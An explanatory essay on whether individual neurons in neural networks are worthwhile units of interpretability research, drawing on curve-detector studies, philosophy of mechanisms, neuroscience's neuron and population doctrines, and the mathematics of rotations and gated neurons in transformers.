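# Are individual neurons and other parts of a neural network worth studying as units?

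## What does it mean to treat a neuron as a unit of analysis?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a large amount of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the arithmetic and the training procedure, but the millions or billions of numbers inside the network are set by that procedure, which adjusts them bit by bit until the outputs improve. So a person can have a network's complete design and every number in it and still not know how it tells a dog from a cat.

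*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the branch of interpretability that examines a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Researchers must therefore choose which parts of the network to examine. Individual neurons are the obvious choice because every network already consists of them. Critics object that a neuron may be an arbitrary part of the network, with no single meaning and little effect on what the network does.

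### The parts of a network

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight (a number that training has set), adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and no constant:

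ReLU(0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6) = ReLU(0.666) = 0.666

This result is the neuron's activation on that input. The activation changes with the input, while the weights stay the same. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, each with its own weights. The layer in Feucht and Bau's example has three neurons, with activations of 0.67, 1.57 and 0.00. (The last neuron's weighted sum is about −3.02, which ReLU sets to zero.) One can also read a weighted combination of the neurons, called a direction. For example, 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second plus 0 times the third is 1.66. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. The layer therefore has infinitely many directions but only three neurons, and most of the dispute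 about neurons starts from that fact.

In networks that process images, a neuron usually has a small grid of weights that slides across the image, producing an activation at every position. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call all of these activations together a channel and use "neuron" for a single position, but most work on interpreting these networks counts the sliding filter as one neuron.

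Language models mostly use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position. This list is the residual stream, and every part of the network adds its output to it. Each layer of a transformer makes two additions. Attention heads go first: a head works out how much weight each position should give to the others, then moves a weighted mix of information between positions. After that an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. In a lightly simplified version of Barez and colleagues' notation, with h for the stream at one position:

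h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

The neurons are in the middle of the second line. Each row of the weight matrix W₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, b₁ holds the constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU. Each column of W₂ holds the direction that one neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A neuron in a language model therefore has a reading side and a writing side, connected by a single number, its activation. Many current models use a gated version, which applies the function to one of two weighted sums and multiplies the result by the other, but each neuron still has a single activation.

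Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" more loosely, for any single number in the output of any component. By that definition, the early language model BERT has 768 neurons per layer and 64 per attention head. The dispute over whether neurons are worth studying is mainly about the hidden units of MLP blocks and their counterparts in image models.

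Finally, a circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that together carry out some behaviour. The units can be neurons, heads, directions or whole blocks, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-offs in choosing between them. Whole layers are few and easy to test one by one, but each contains too much to interpret. Neurons are small, and a researcher can list and test them all, though many respond to several unrelated things. Directions may match human concepts better, but there are too many to list, so finding the useful ones usually means training an extra component on top of the network, which introduces its own errors.

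### The proposal

In March 2020, six researchers at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, an essay that shaped much of the later work. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed treating single neurons, and even single weights, as "worthy of serious investigation", and being willing to spend thousands of hours tracing how they connect. Most interpretability work, they observed, instead sought a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They compared their approach to the microscope, which let biologists study cells and so changed the questions they asked.

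"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The paper's glossary defines a meaningful feature as one that responds to a property of the input that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

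Olah and colleagues called the essay's claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive and one of which was badly wrong. They meant their own claims both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. Either kind could be true without the other. Neurons might have clear roles, yet studying them might be a slow way to learn anything about a large model. Or treating neurons as units might be only a rough approximation but a very convenient one.

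The essay's official unit is the direction, so it is only partly a defence of neurons in particular. Olah and colleagues wrote that single neurons were often the most helpful directions to talk about, but they also reported exceptions, including a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) has since taken the stronger position that a network's own neurons and circuits are its legible building blocks.

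The essay insisted that statements about small parts are falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The essay's main example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Ten neurons in one of its early layers respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The network developed these curve detectors even though its training rewarded only correct labels for photographs. Olah and colleagues chose curves as an intermediate case, because almost everyone accepts that networks contain edge detectors, while many people doubt that they contain detectors for ears or cars.

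They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then ran the behavioural experiments at length, often on a single neuron labelled 3b:379.

The first argument uses feature visualisation, in which a program starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. For these neurons, the result is always a picture of a curve, even when the program is also optimising for variety. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the link between the curve and the neuron's activation is causal.

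We can learn little about how a neuron responds to ordinary photographs from an image built to maximize its activation, though, so the next argument is based on the data. Neuron 3b:379 activated most strongly on clean curves at the expected angle, and weakly on curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Its weighted sum was near zero for straight lines and strongly negative for curves more than 45 degrees off. Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, and the labels separated cleanly by activation.

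The detailed numbers are less clear-cut. The neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, and then usually weakly. Strong firing is so rare that, after weighting by how often each level of activation occurs, most images labelled "curve" are ones where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues blamed this partly on labelling errors. They preferred another measure, which multiplies each level of activation by its frequency to show what makes up most of the neuron's output. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and when they drew pictures of what had excited the neuron in the unlabelled cases, many showed faint curves that the human eye had missed. Their explanation is plausible, but the pictures are not an independent check on it. The method builds them from whatever the previous layer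 contributed, and the main contributors there are line and curve detectors, so one would expect some curves to appear in any case.

Artificial images gave firmer results. Simple computer-drawn curves raised the neurons' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average, and the curves' colour and whether they were filled in made little difference. Many of the photographs that most activate 3b:379 show clocks, but its response to bare arcs shows that it doesn't respond only to clocks. Sharp corners activated the neurons less than curves did, and the activation increased as the corners became rounder. But the detectors are fragile, because changes in angle or curvature too small for a person to notice could change the activation by several standard deviations.

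The argument from joint tuning rests on an experiment in which researchers rotated photographs that excite one neuron. As that neuron stopped firing, the neuron for the next orientation started. Together, the ten neurons cover the circle of orientations, with some gaps.

The remaining three arguments come from the weights. First, a 5 × 5 grid of weights links an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, and the positive weights in that grid trace out a curve. The weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative in the same places. One can read from these weights that the later detector responds when, at each point along a curve, a short piece of curve runs the right way. Second, the neurons in the following layer that draw on the curve detectors are ones for which curves should be useful, such as detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces.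 Third, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set every weight of a small network by hand, using only their account of how curve detection works. On drawn curves, the artificial neurons roughly matched the originals across a range of sizes and angles.

Together these arguments make a strong case, mostly because they have different weaknesses. If feature visualisation had missed a second kind of trigger, it would probably have shown up in the photographs or the weights. Olah and colleagues conceded that some rare secondary trigger might still exist, and that the circuit contains many smaller weights whose function they did not understand. Nobody could say for certain why the neurons also respond to small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb.

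The larger gap is that all seven arguments rest on the assumption that the neuron is the thing to explain. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, reexamined the same layer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Some of the directions it learned matched the known curve neurons. Others detected curves at orientations in the gaps between those neurons. A neuron that fires for curves at two very different angles split mainly into three directions, one for each angle and one for both. The direction for both angles shrank when Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer directions at a time. Gorton presented these as early examples, not the results of a systematic survey.

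*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) went further and concluded that the curve neurons all read from one continuous curve manifold, a smooth family of activation patterns in which position corresponds to properties of the curve in the image. If that is right, each neuron samples a continuous quantity at one value. The seven arguments would have had the same results whether or not it is right, so they show that 3b:379 detects curves but not whether the neuron, the family of ten or the whole continuum is the best unit to study.

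### Five things that "worth studying" can mean

Part of the trouble is that people who argue over whether a unit is worth studying are often asking different questions. There are at least five:

1. Does the unit have a role that someone can state?
2. Does the network's behaviour depend on it?
3. Is it more than an accident of the coordinates someone chose?
4. Does what people say about it hold on new inputs, and in other networks?
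5. Does knowing the parts help with the whole?

A unit can pass any one of these tests and fail others. Suppose a neuron fires only on French text, but all its outgoing weights are zero. It has a clear role, yet deleting it would change nothing. The example is artificial, but Mueller and colleagues warn that units often correlate with a concept without playing any part in how the network handles it.

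To test for dependence, researchers intervene. They run the network once as normal and once with the unit forced to a different value, often zero or its average (this is ablation), and compare the outputs. Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect of a unit z on input x as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is some measure of the output, z₁ is the unit's natural value and z₂ the forced one. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.6 after the intervention, the indirect effect is 0.3. The curve detectors have strong evidence for their role and somewhat less here. The weights show that later neurons draw on them, but none of the seven arguments measures how much worse InceptionV1 classifies photographs without them. And a unit can matter a great deal while its role stays obscure. Sajjad and colleagues point out that methods for finding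 the neurons behind a prediction do not reveal what those neurons have learned.

The question about coordinates is whether the network's computation depends on the choice of axes. A transformer's residual stream is like a map, whose axes can be rotated without moving the towns. One could rotate the stream's axes, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get exactly the same outputs, so the arithmetic gives no reason to study its fourth number rather than a mixture of the fourth and the ninth. The hidden units of an MLP block are different, because the function σ acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the computation. Barez and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Having a privileged basis doesn't show that individual neurons are meaningful, since the neurons of an untrained network with random weights form one too. A mixture of neurons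 may also track a concept and affect the model's behaviour without lying along a privileged axis.

Any description of a unit is also a prediction. If we describe a neuron as a curve detector, we are predicting how it will respond to images nobody has tried yet, and perhaps what we would find in a different network. In 2020 there was little evidence about other networks. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several image models, but called this evidence anecdotal. A description can also be reliable without being very informative. "This neuron is silent on most inputs" might well hold on new data and in many other networks, but it doesn't explain what the neuron is for. A precise account of a neuron that exists in only one network could be much more useful, if a great many people use that network.

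Understanding parts of a network is different from understanding the whole. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons in InceptionV1 and spent months, though they add that they had the basic idea at first glance. They ended up knowing those neurons about as well as anyone has known any part of a network, but they could not have used that knowledge to predict which photographs InceptionV1 gets wrong. Researchers can also learn something useful about the whole without understanding each part well. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons was enough to control how a language model matches verbs to their subjects. Researchers can use such a circuit to change the model's behaviour whether or not they know what each neuron does.

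Researchers on the same side of the dispute do not always test the same things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, list three ways neurons could have failed as units of analysis. They might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, they might take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description, or their descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when they fire. Even if neurons avoid all three problems, it remains open whether a million such descriptions would let anyone predict what the model will do next.

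## When is a part of a complex system worth studying by itself?

Scientists studied complex systems by taking them apart long before artificial neural networks existed. Philosophers have proposed general tests for when this works, and neuroscientists have argued for more than half a century about whether single brain cells are the right thing to record. Much of the current dispute about artificial neurons repeats one of these debates.

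### Strong links inside, weak links outside

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. His example is a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. For a given temperature difference, heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, slowly between neighbours on either side of a room wall, and not directly between cubicles that don't touch.

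Suppose the cubicles start at very different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room will have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms will still differ. After a few days, the whole building will be at one temperature. Simon concluded that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. Someone studying one room can therefore ignore most of what happens elsewhere, and even over the long run needs only one temperature reading for each of the other rooms.

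Very few of the systems we can imagine have this property. Simon argued that many natural ones do, because complex things form much faster from stable subassemblies. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. One assembles stable units of about ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. If the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for each part added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as the first.

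This argument probably doesn't carry over to neural networks, because training adjusts weights throughout the network at once rather than joining finished pieces together. Simon also raised the possibility that the world may look hierarchical partly because we fail to notice or understand the systems that aren't. Someone who searches a network for neurons that are easy to interpret, and finds curve detectors, may similarly miss the parts that are harder to understand.

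Simon's measure compares the links inside a unit with the weaker links between units, but an artificial neuron has no internal parts to link. Neurons in the same MLP block have no direct connections to each other, and they all read from and write to the residual stream, which every other block also uses. (Simon allowed for a hub of this kind in economies, where consumption has strong links to most industries.) In another respect, a neuron fits very well, because it may take in thousands of numbers but outputs only its activation. Anyone who knows the activation can ignore how it arose, much as one temperature reading can describe a whole room.

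A neuron is a convenient place to take a measurement, but that is no reason to expect it to do a whole job by itself. If a network has nearly decomposable parts, they are more likely to be groups of neurons with strong connections across layers. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as an open question when a network can be meaningfully decomposed at all. It also warns that splitting a classifier into pieces can preserve its average performance while making its behaviour inconsistent on borderline cases.

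### Changing the part, engaging the whole

Philosophers of biology have approached the question through mechanisms, which Machamer, Darden and Craver define in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000) as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". When one brain cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that cross a gap and bind to receptors, changing the receiving cell's voltage. A list of the molecules and receptors would explain little without a description of these activities.

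On this account, something is a part only in relation to a particular behaviour. Craver, Glennan and Povich write in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that there is no mechanism of the worm, only mechanisms for things the worm does, such as backing away when something touches its head. So we can't say whether a neuron is worth studying until we name a behaviour.

In 2007 Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. Critics replied that nobody can intervene on a whole behaviour separately from its parts, because the behaviour consists of what the parts do. Craver and his co-authors therefore revised the test, and now treat a behaviour as a process from an input to an output and ask whether the part lies on the causal path between the two.

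To see how this works for an artificial neuron, suppose we suspect that one neuron in a language model helps it choose "are" over "is" after a plural subject. The input is "The keys to the cabinet", and the output is the probability of "are" as the next word. The revised test asks for four results (the numbers here are made up):

1. *Engaging the behaviour engages the part.* The neuron's activation is about 3 when the subject is plural and about 0 when it is singular.
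2. *Blocking the part disrupts the behaviour.* When we force the activation to 0 on the plural sentence, the probability of "are" falls from 0.9 to 0.6.
3. *Stimulating the part produces the behaviour.* When we force the activation to 3 on "The key to the cabinet", the probability of "are" rises from 0.05 to 0.7.
4. *The values match.* The activations we force are in the range the neuron reaches by itself.

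The last condition is easy to overlook. Brushing a worm's head makes a touch-sensing cell fire faster. Making the cell fire fast enough will kill the cell, but brushing the head can't make it fire that fast. Similarly, forcing our neuron's activation to 300 might change the model's next word without helping us understand how the model normally handles plurals.

If all four results hold, we have good evidence that the neuron is part of the mechanism for this behaviour. The seven arguments for the curve detectors mainly concern the first result.

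Failing the test is much weaker evidence than passing it. Losing one kidney may not change the concentration of a person's blood, because the other kidney compensates, even though both normally help regulate it. The test also misses passive parts. A bicycle won't go without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that joins the pedals, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket. A neural network could similarly contain a neuron with a backup, or a neuron with a nearly constant output that later layers rely on.

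Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised test therefore provides no way to show that something is *not* a part. This limits its use here, because critics of studying individual neurons often want to show exactly that. Craver's 2007 version did include a rule for irrelevance, which required that neither kind of manipulation had an effect. By that standard, switching a neuron off and seeing no change provides only half of the evidence needed.

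Passing the test also doesn't show that neurons are the best parts to choose. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, apply it to swimming fish, which gain thrust from swirls in the water around them. Fish produce these swirls as they swim, and when experimenters added more, the fish kept swimming steadily with less muscle activity. By this test, a patch of moving water can be part of a fish's propulsion system even though it is outside the fish's body. Likewise, a direction that mixes 50 neurons could meet all four conditions as easily as a single neuron could.

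Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers can choose how to divide up a network according to their purpose, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. Biologists likewise study ecosystems, organs and molecules without supposing that one of these levels is the true one. This seems right, but it leaves plenty to argue about, because whether neurons serve a given purpose better than the alternatives is a matter of fact.

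### Recording one brain cell at a time

Neuroscience has studied single units for longer than any other field. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), the dominant view for about a hundred years was the neuron doctrine, which held that the way to understand the nervous system is to understand the responses of individual cells (here meaning biological neurons) and their roles in larger circuits.

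The doctrine's greatest successes were in vision. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting shapes onto a screen. Small spots of light, which excite cells in the retina, had little effect. What worked was a bar or edge at the right angle and in the right place, and if the experimenters turned it far enough, the cell stopped responding. Other cells also preferred a particular angle but were less fussy about position. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a cell of the fussier type adds up signals from cells with small round receptive fields that lie in a row. That is a circuit in the modern sense: it explains what one unit does by what feeds into it. (Edge detectors also form in artificial networks that process images.)

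Horace Barlow turned such findings into a general theory in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). He argued that perception should be explained at the level of single cells, and that the senses represent the world with as few active cells as possible. In his theory, a high-level cell stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word, and faster firing means greater certainty that this thing is present. Each perception involves a few of these cells firing together, rather than just one, much as a sentence combines a few words.

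The most striking evidence for such cells comes from *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), a study of eight epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The researchers showed each patient about 90 pictures, noted which ones excited a cell, and later showed several different views of the people and objects in those pictures. They recorded 993 units, some of which were single cells and others small clusters that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to varied views of the same person or thing. One unit in the hippocampus responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other faces. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name.

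Researchers later called these "concept cells". The name suggests more than the recordings can support, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues were careful not to overstate their findings. Some units responded to more than one person. The patients also saw only a tiny sample of the things they knew, and if 90 pictures are enough to find one that excites a cell, the cell probably responds to many others they weren't shown. The experiment also provides only the first of the four results in Craver's revised test. The researchers showed a picture and recorded the cell, but did not silence it to see whether the patient could still recognise Jennifer Aniston.

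### From cells to populations

Cells in other parts of the brain looked much less tidy. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, in *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2013), analysed recordings from 237 cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. In two different tasks, the monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they had seen them. Many cells responded to particular combinations of object, order and task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and Black and colleagues treat it as the biological counterpart of polysemantic neurons.

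Cells that respond to combinations of things are hard to describe, but a simple case shows why a brain might need them. Suppose an animal should act when exactly one of two things, A and B, is present. Let A and B each be 1 when present and 0 when absent. If one cell signals A and another signals B, a third cell that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of their signals can't solve this, whatever the weights. Adding a cell that fires only when both are present, so that its activity is A × B, makes the problem solvable. The third cell can then use the sum A + B − 2AB, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is present and 0 otherwise.

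Rigotti and colleagues found that the population carried information that was missing from its cells' average preferences. After cancelling out each cell's overall preference for one task or the other, they could still tell from the population's activity which task the monkey was doing. When the monkeys made mistakes, the activity varied in fewer independent ways, which suggests that the mixing was useful to them.

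Findings like these led some neuroscientists to propose a rival doctrine. Saxena and Cunningham argued in *Towards the Neural Population Doctrine* (2019) that in many brain areas the basic unit of computation is the population of neurons. Ebitz and Hayden made a similar case for the study of thinking and memory in *The Population Doctrine in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2021). On this view, the activity of n cells at one moment is a point in an n-dimensional space in which each cell is just one axis, and researchers should study how the point moves and which directions carry which information.

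The two doctrines conflict less than their names suggest. The Jennifer Aniston unit was in the hippocampus, while Rigotti and colleagues studied the prefrontal cortex, and there is no obvious reason for both regions to use the same kind of code. A brain can also have distinct parts even if its individual cells respond to a mix of variables.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, demonstrated the latter point in small artificial networks trained on 11 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. For two tasks with nothing in common, they looked for one part of the network whose removal would impair only the first task and another whose removal would impair only the second, then scored how cleanly the damage separated. In networks that used the tanh function, the score was 0.00 when the parts were sets of neurons ranked by how much they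 specialised, and 0.08 after a search for a better way to sort the neurons. The score rose to 0.37 when they could first rotate the axes, and to 0.47 when they could also stretch and skew them.

So these networks did have fairly separate parts, each a group of directions spanning multiple neurons. In networks that used softplus as their activation function, sorting by neurons already scored 0.59, and rotation raised this only to 0.73. These scores are for one pair of tasks in small networks. For large image and language models, Saha and colleagues mainly measured similarity instead of damage. Still, the experiment shows that a network with mixed neurons may have separate parts, and that even a small design choice, such as the activation function, can affect whether neurons line up with those parts.

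### The connectionists' argument

Researchers who built artificial networks in the 1980s had already argued against giving each concept its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986) described networks in which a pattern across many units represents each concept, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

One of their arguments was that a group of units can represent a position more accurately if each unit responds to a larger area. Suppose a network must represent the position of a dot on a surface, and each unit is active when the dot is inside that unit's circular zone. If the zones are small and don't overlap, 100 units can distinguish only about 100 positions. If the zones are large and overlap, the set of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of any zone, and the dot crosses more edges when the zones are larger. In a space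 of k dimensions, with n units whose zones have radius r, accuracy grows in proportion to n × r^(k−1). Doubling the radius therefore doubles the accuracy for a dot on a surface, even though each unit alone locates the dot less precisely. Two dots close together are hard to tell apart, so the method works best when only a few things are present at once.

Paul Smolensky argued that a concept might not have one fixed pattern. In a 1988 example, he took the pattern for a cup of coffee and subtracted the pattern for an empty cup. The remainder represents coffee as a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee leaves something more like granules. Smolensky concluded that coffee has a family of overlapping patterns, which depend on context.

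These arguments count against networks with one unit for each everyday concept, but they don't rule out single units with describable roles. In Smolensky's example, the units stand for small properties such as being a hot liquid. In 1986, Hinton trained a network on the relationships within two families, one English and one Italian. No unit stood for any one person, but one mostly distinguished the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. Because this representation was distributed with respect to people but quite local with respect to generations, it helps to specify which concepts are meant when calling a representation distributed.

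### The Donkey Kong transistor

In all these cases, nobody knew the right answer in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

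In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors that mattered to only one game carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that were required to start that game but not the others. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that, for example, one of them is a Donkey Kong transistor.

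Measuring the transistors' activity was no more reliable. Some switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as the firing rate of a cell in the visual cortex might. But none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show has a direct connection to pixel brightness.

Engineers understand the 6502 by its parts: transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders belong to a unit that does arithmetic. So the experiment doesn't show that studying parts is futile. It went wrong in how it matched parts to behaviours. Starting Donkey Kong is too broad a behaviour to attribute to a single transistor. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more by removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Craver's test wouldn't have solved this by itself, because a transistor in an adder may well be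 part of the mechanism that starts Donkey Kong even though starting the game isn't its function.

The study offers little support for the population doctrine. Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity of whole regions and found rhythms that resembled brain waves, but they learned little from them about the computation. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them did little to explain how the processor works.

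The comparison has limits. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, used mostly classic methods, and warned against generalising too freely from chips to brains. Every transistor in the 6502 is of the same type and has only three terminals, so its role comes almost entirely from its position in the wiring. An artificial neuron may have thousands of incoming weights, each set by training, and researchers can learn a lot from those weights about what the neuron responds to, as they did for the curve detectors.

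### Complete access

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists drugs, electrical stimulation, light-sensitive cells and the removal of genes as ways neuroscientists intervene on brains to find mechanisms. Most of these methods affect many cells at once or take weeks of preparation, and a damaged brain may reorganise itself before anyone can test it. Researchers with a copy of an artificial network have none of these problems. They can read the activation of every neuron and the value of every weight, and set any of them to any number. They can run the same input twice with one neuron changed and attribute the whole difference in output to that change. They can also test a neuron on millions of images or passages to find out what else it responds to, whereas Quian Quiroga and colleagues could show a patient only about 90 pictures.

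Complete information has not always led to understanding, though. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm behaves (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). Jonas and Kording had even better access to the 6502 than biologists have to the worm, and they recognised the Donkey Kong transistor as a mistake because they already knew about adders and registers from engineers. According to Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, nobody knows what the brain's corresponding modules are, or whether it has any. The same is true of a trained network, whose designers chose the layers and the number of neurons but did not specify what the neurons would do.

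## Why would a neuron mean more than any other direction?

The neurons of a layer are only one of many sets of axes that can describe its activations. Critics of studying single neurons argue that the neuron axes are no more likely to be meaningful than any others. Whether they are right depends on what operations the network applies to the activations, and on how those operations affect what the network learns in training.

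### Rotating a layer

For one kind of network, the critics are certainly right. Suppose a network computes nothing but weighted sums. The first layer turns an input x into h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. Let R be a rotation and Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it. If we replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ, the output is

W₂RᵀRW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is what it was before, for every input. Every neuron in the middle now has different weights and different activations, yet the network computes the same function. Black and colleagues point out that, given this freedom, it isn't obvious why single neurons would come to represent single properties.

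Real networks also apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, so the argument doesn't hold for them. For example, ReLU turns h = (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating h by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change because neither number is negative, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so the neuron axes are special to the computation. The only changes of axes that can be undone after ReLU without affecting the result are trivial ones, such as reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights.

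Black and colleagues describe another hypothesis, that functions like ReLU encourage a network to put independent properties on separate neurons. To see why they might, let a and b be the strengths of two unrelated properties, neither ever negative. If each has its own neuron, ReLU leaves both unchanged. Suppose instead that one neuron computes a + b and the other a − b. When a = 1 and b = 3, the neurons compute 4 and −2, and ReLU changes the −2 to 0. If a later layer calculates a and b as half the sum and half the difference of these outputs, it gets 2 for both instead of 1 and 3.

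But training could avoid this damage without separating the properties. Adding a constant of 10 to the second neuron's sum would keep it above zero on ordinary inputs, so ReLU would leave it unchanged and the mixed neurons would work as well as the separate ones. The properties that are useful to a network also may not be ones that people have words for, and if there are more of them than neurons, some will have to share. ReLU therefore makes training more likely to align properties with individual neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will find those neurons meaningful.

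### Neurons with a gate

Neurons in current language models are a little more complicated. The Llama and OLMo models use a design called SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close variant. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe each such neuron by three lists of weights. Two of them read from the residual stream x (after a rescaling step), and the third writes to it:

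activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

addition to the stream = activation × w_out

Each dot stands for a weighted sum. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^−z), which is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and slightly below zero in between. So the first sum acts as a gate. When it is strongly negative, the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever the second sum is. When the gate is open, the second sum determines both the size and the sign of the activation:

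| Gate sum | Second sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports that these four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions, so it isn't enough to look at a neuron's positive activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" to the stream. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds "John" by subtracting w_out. The choice of which sign to call positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's effect unchanged.

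The rotation argument fails here too, because each neuron multiplies its own gate by its own second sum, and a rotation would mix these with those of other neurons. However complicated the calculation that sets its activation, the neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour.

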